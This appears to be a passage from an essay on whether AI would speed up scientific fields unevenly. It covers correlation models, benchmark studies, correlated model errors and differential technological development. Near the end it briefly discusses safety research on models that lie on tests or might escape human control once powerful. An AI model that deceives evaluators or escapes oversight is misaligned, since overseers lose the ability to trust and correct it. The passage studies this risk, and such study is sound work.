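Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most serious bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, apparently because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them worked on the wrong subjects and didn't know AI companies' unpublished methods. He also expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of each chip by avoiding mistakes and choosing better experiments.

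Jaffe and Sherburn measured a 2.3-fold advantage in computing efficiency, well short of the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. If that advantage kept doubling every three months, it would reach tenfold within about seven months, but the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly.

In this sequence, some fields would speed up years after others. Even after a breakthrough year in AI research, chemistry might progress no faster until suitable robots existed. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore implies a wide gap between AI research and laboratory science in the early stages, rather than a general acceleration.

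### A simple model of correlated progress

A field's growth in a given year can be split into a common part, which depends on AI and is the same for every field, and a part of its own, which depends on things like a new telescope or a failed trial. If the parts are independent of one another, the correlation between two fields is

correlation = common variance / (common variance + own variance)

Variance measures how much something changes from year to year. Suppose the common part has a variance of 1 and each field's own part has a variance of 9. The correlation between two fields is then 1/10, or 0.1, so a good year in one field is only weak evidence of a good year in another. If the variance of the common part rises to 9, the correlation rises to 9/18, or 0.5.

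The correlation between fields depends on how much the common part of their growth varies from year to year, not on its size. If AI added the same amount to every field's growth every year, all fields would advance faster but would be no more correlated than before. The correlation also stays at 0.1 if AI triples each field's growth in good and bad years alike, because the common and field-specific variances both rise ninefold. A century of progress in a decade would therefore make fields more correlated only if AI improved unevenly, with long waits between big jumps.

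Aschenbrenner expects AI companies to do only one or two very large training runs during the fastest year of AI progress, each combining many improvements. If so, scientists outside these companies would get a few large jumps in AI ability instead of a steady stream of small ones.

The model is more realistic if AI helps some fields more than others. Suppose the common part counts double in fields such as mathematics and half in fields such as drug development, and both variances are 9.

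| Two fields | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI helps both a lot | 0.8 |
| AI helps one a lot and the other a little | 0.4 |
| AI helps both a little | 0.2 |

Fields like mathematics and computer science would move almost as a group, while experimental fields would remain fairly independent of one another.

In the basic model, a funder who spreads money evenly over ten fields could also end up with about as much risk as a single field used to carry. Spreading the money divides the variance of the fields' own parts by ten but leaves the common part unchanged. When the common variance rises from 1 to 9, the variance of the funder's average result therefore rises from 1.9 to 9.9. Before the change, putting all the money into one field would have given a variance of 10.

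### What fields would share

New models are the most obvious common influence on different fields. OpenAI's October release advanced many branches of mathematics on the same day, and a general model that is also good at chemistry and biology could similarly advance several sciences at once. The supply of computing power is also a common influence, at least for groups that train or run large models.

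A court ruling, regulation or bankruptcy could also make a widely used model unavailable to laboratories in every field at once. Most laboratories could switch within weeks if a rival had a model that was nearly as good. A restriction on all the leading models would be harder to work around, and its effects would look like a general slowdown in science.

Other parts of progress would remain separate because each field depends on its own trials, instruments and regulation. A failed cancer trial, for example, doesn't delay a space telescope. Institutions also have their own timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine nearly a month after the trial results, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Using AI to design the vaccine faster would not have shortened that wait.

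Delays can also hide a common influence. Suppose a new model helps mathematicians within a month and leads to better drugs eight years later. The two fields' yearly results would hardly be correlated, even though the same model caused progress in both. Economists looking for correlated progress would have to compare fields at different delays, as Liu and Ma did when they followed patents over ten years.

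### Do AI's skills in different subjects improve together?

Nobody has measured whether AI is making progress in different sciences more correlated. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models' skills. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

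*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among scores on 12 benchmarks, using 96 versions of recent models. A single factor accounted for 79% of the differences in scores. Much of that factor seems to reflect release dates, since newer models are better at almost everything. After Zhu removed the effect of release dates, the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error includes no fall at all.

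These correlations are easy to misread because they compare scores, not gains. Suppose four successive models gain 5, 15, 5 and 15 points in mathematics, and 15, 5, 15 and 5 points in biology. If both subjects start at zero, the mathematics scores are 5, 20, 25 and 40, and the biology scores are 15, 20, 35 and 40. The scores have a correlation of 0.92, even though every large gain in one subject comes with a small gain in the other. High correlations between benchmarks therefore show that AI improves at many subjects over time, but not that it improves at them simultaneously.

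There is also some evidence that AI models' skills are becoming less correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the differences on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. The later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's larger and newer sample still has one dominant factor.

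The reason for the common factor in benchmark scores may matter more than its size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that AI models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or that developers may work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at long computer tasks but weaker at advanced mathematics, which matches the company's focus on programming. An improvement made for programmers will also help chemists if a single ability is responsible, but if developers work on each skill separately, chemists will benefit only while a company thinks chemistry is worth the cost.

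METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) comes closer to measuring growth itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, this length was doubling every two to six months. For tasks done with a computer's screen and mouse, it was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, so AI was about two years behind on these tasks. For self-driving, it was doubling only about every 20 months.

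These results, which run to early 2025, support a middle position. AI's desk-based skills seem to be improving at broadly similar rates from very different starting points, while driving, the one physical skill in the study, falls further behind each year. Laboratory robots may progress more like self-driving cars than like AI in mathematics contests, though a single example is weak evidence. METR also warns that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to score, which are also the tasks on which AI developers can most easily improve performance.

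### Shared mistakes

AI models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed on a wrong answer, even if different companies had made them. Using several companies' models may therefore give scientists less protection against mistakes as the models improve.

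Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied how often language models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model much like the one for scientific fields, in which each AI's results depend on a common factor and a factor of its own, predicted only 2.1%. The common-factor model for fields might likewise underestimate how often many fields stall at once, because the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often everything fails together.

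Seventeen problems are a small sample, and every model may have failed some of them only because the official answer is wrong. But Chen found a higher rate, 12.7%, for difficult science questions when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

If a thousand laboratories ask different models the same question and get the same wrong answer, they may take the models' agreement as confirmation. Scientists would probably discover the mistake sooner in fields with quick experiments than in those where a test takes years. The same error could therefore delay chemists by a month and ageing researchers by a decade.

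Copies of a single model have even more in common. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together, because all hundred would have had the same biases. This complicates forecasts that count AI researchers by the million. Trammell also argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it hires, because they have to design, install and test one improvement before they can judge the next.

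In Trammell's model, research speeds up explosively only if methods of dividing and combining work improve fast enough to keep millions of AI researchers busy. If those methods improve more slowly, progress takes longer to accelerate or settles at a higher steady rate. Nobody has measured how fast the methods improve, and they may improve faster in some fields than in others. A thousand mathematical problems are easier to divide among a thousand copies of an AI than the design of one engine is.

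AI copies may not always share the same biases. Trammell expects developers eventually to train different copies in different ways, which could make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size. But developers would need a reason to pay for this, and customers who want the single best answer today give them little incentive.

### Could more results mean less understanding?

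In their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more output means more progress. They argue that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously while progress, on several measures, has not. If scientists' ability to absorb and build on new ideas is what limits progress, using AI to produce more papers would do little to speed it up. They also worry that accurate predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' movements quite well while believing that everything circled the Earth, and better predictions might have given them less reason to look for another theory.

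The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports their view, because nobody has yet explained it in a form people can learn from. A forecaster who measures progress by what mathematicians understand would be more cautious about calling 2026 an extraordinary year than one who counts solved problems.

The objection is weaker where people mainly want a result that works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. AI could also help researchers understand results by explaining and checking them, and it may get better at this as its other skills improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives more reason to expect understanding to lag behind discovery than to expect science as a whole to slow down. The lag would probably be longest in fields like mathematics, where AI produces results fastest and understanding is much of what researchers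 want.

### Why the order of advances matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up by the same amount, history would follow the same course in less time. But uneven acceleration can change the order in which technologies arrive.

Suppose a new biological weapon would take ten years to develop and a vaccine against it eight, so the vaccine would arrive two years before the weapon. Now suppose AI speeds up work on the weapon tenfold, because most of it happens on a computer, but speeds up work on the vaccine only fourfold, because the vaccine needs trials. The weapon now arrives after one year and the vaccine after two. Both fields have advanced much faster, but people are less safe because they spend a year without a vaccine against the weapon.

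In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle for such cases called differential technological development. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The principle doesn't require anyone to stop a technology forever. Even if somebody will eventually develop every possible technology, governments and funders can still influence which ones come first.

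The principle is hard to apply when the same discovery helps both defenders and attackers. A better model of how proteins bind could help a vaccine designer and a weapon designer equally. Funders have more control over later steps, such as building vaccine factories, which help defenders much more than attackers.

Research on AI safety, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm, has a similar problem with order. Some of it gets quick feedback, as when a researcher measures how often a model lies on a test, changes the training, and measures again. There is no such test for other safety questions, like whether a model that behaves well today would still do so if it had the power to escape human control. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that people will find it much harder to judge AI's work on conceptual questions than its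 work on experiments with clear scores. AI developers could then make their systems more powerful faster than anyone learns how to keep them safe.

Philosophy may lag for the same reason. Jones's model would place it with mathematics, since nearly all of its tasks are mental, but neither software nor experiments can show whether an argument about the moral status of AI systems is right. AI could write many good arguments on each side without bringing philosophers any closer to agreement. A lag in philosophy could have practical consequences, because MacAskill and Moorhouse count the rights of digital beings among the questions that people may have to answer during the accelerated decade.

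They recommend starting early on work that AI can't easily speed up, such as designing laws for digital beings and improving how governments make decisions. AI may later do much of this work better, but some decisions will be made before it can, and people will need time to agree on the answers. The same reasoning applies to medicine. A government could run human trials of a general method for making vaccines now, before a specific threat appears, so that less testing remains when one does.
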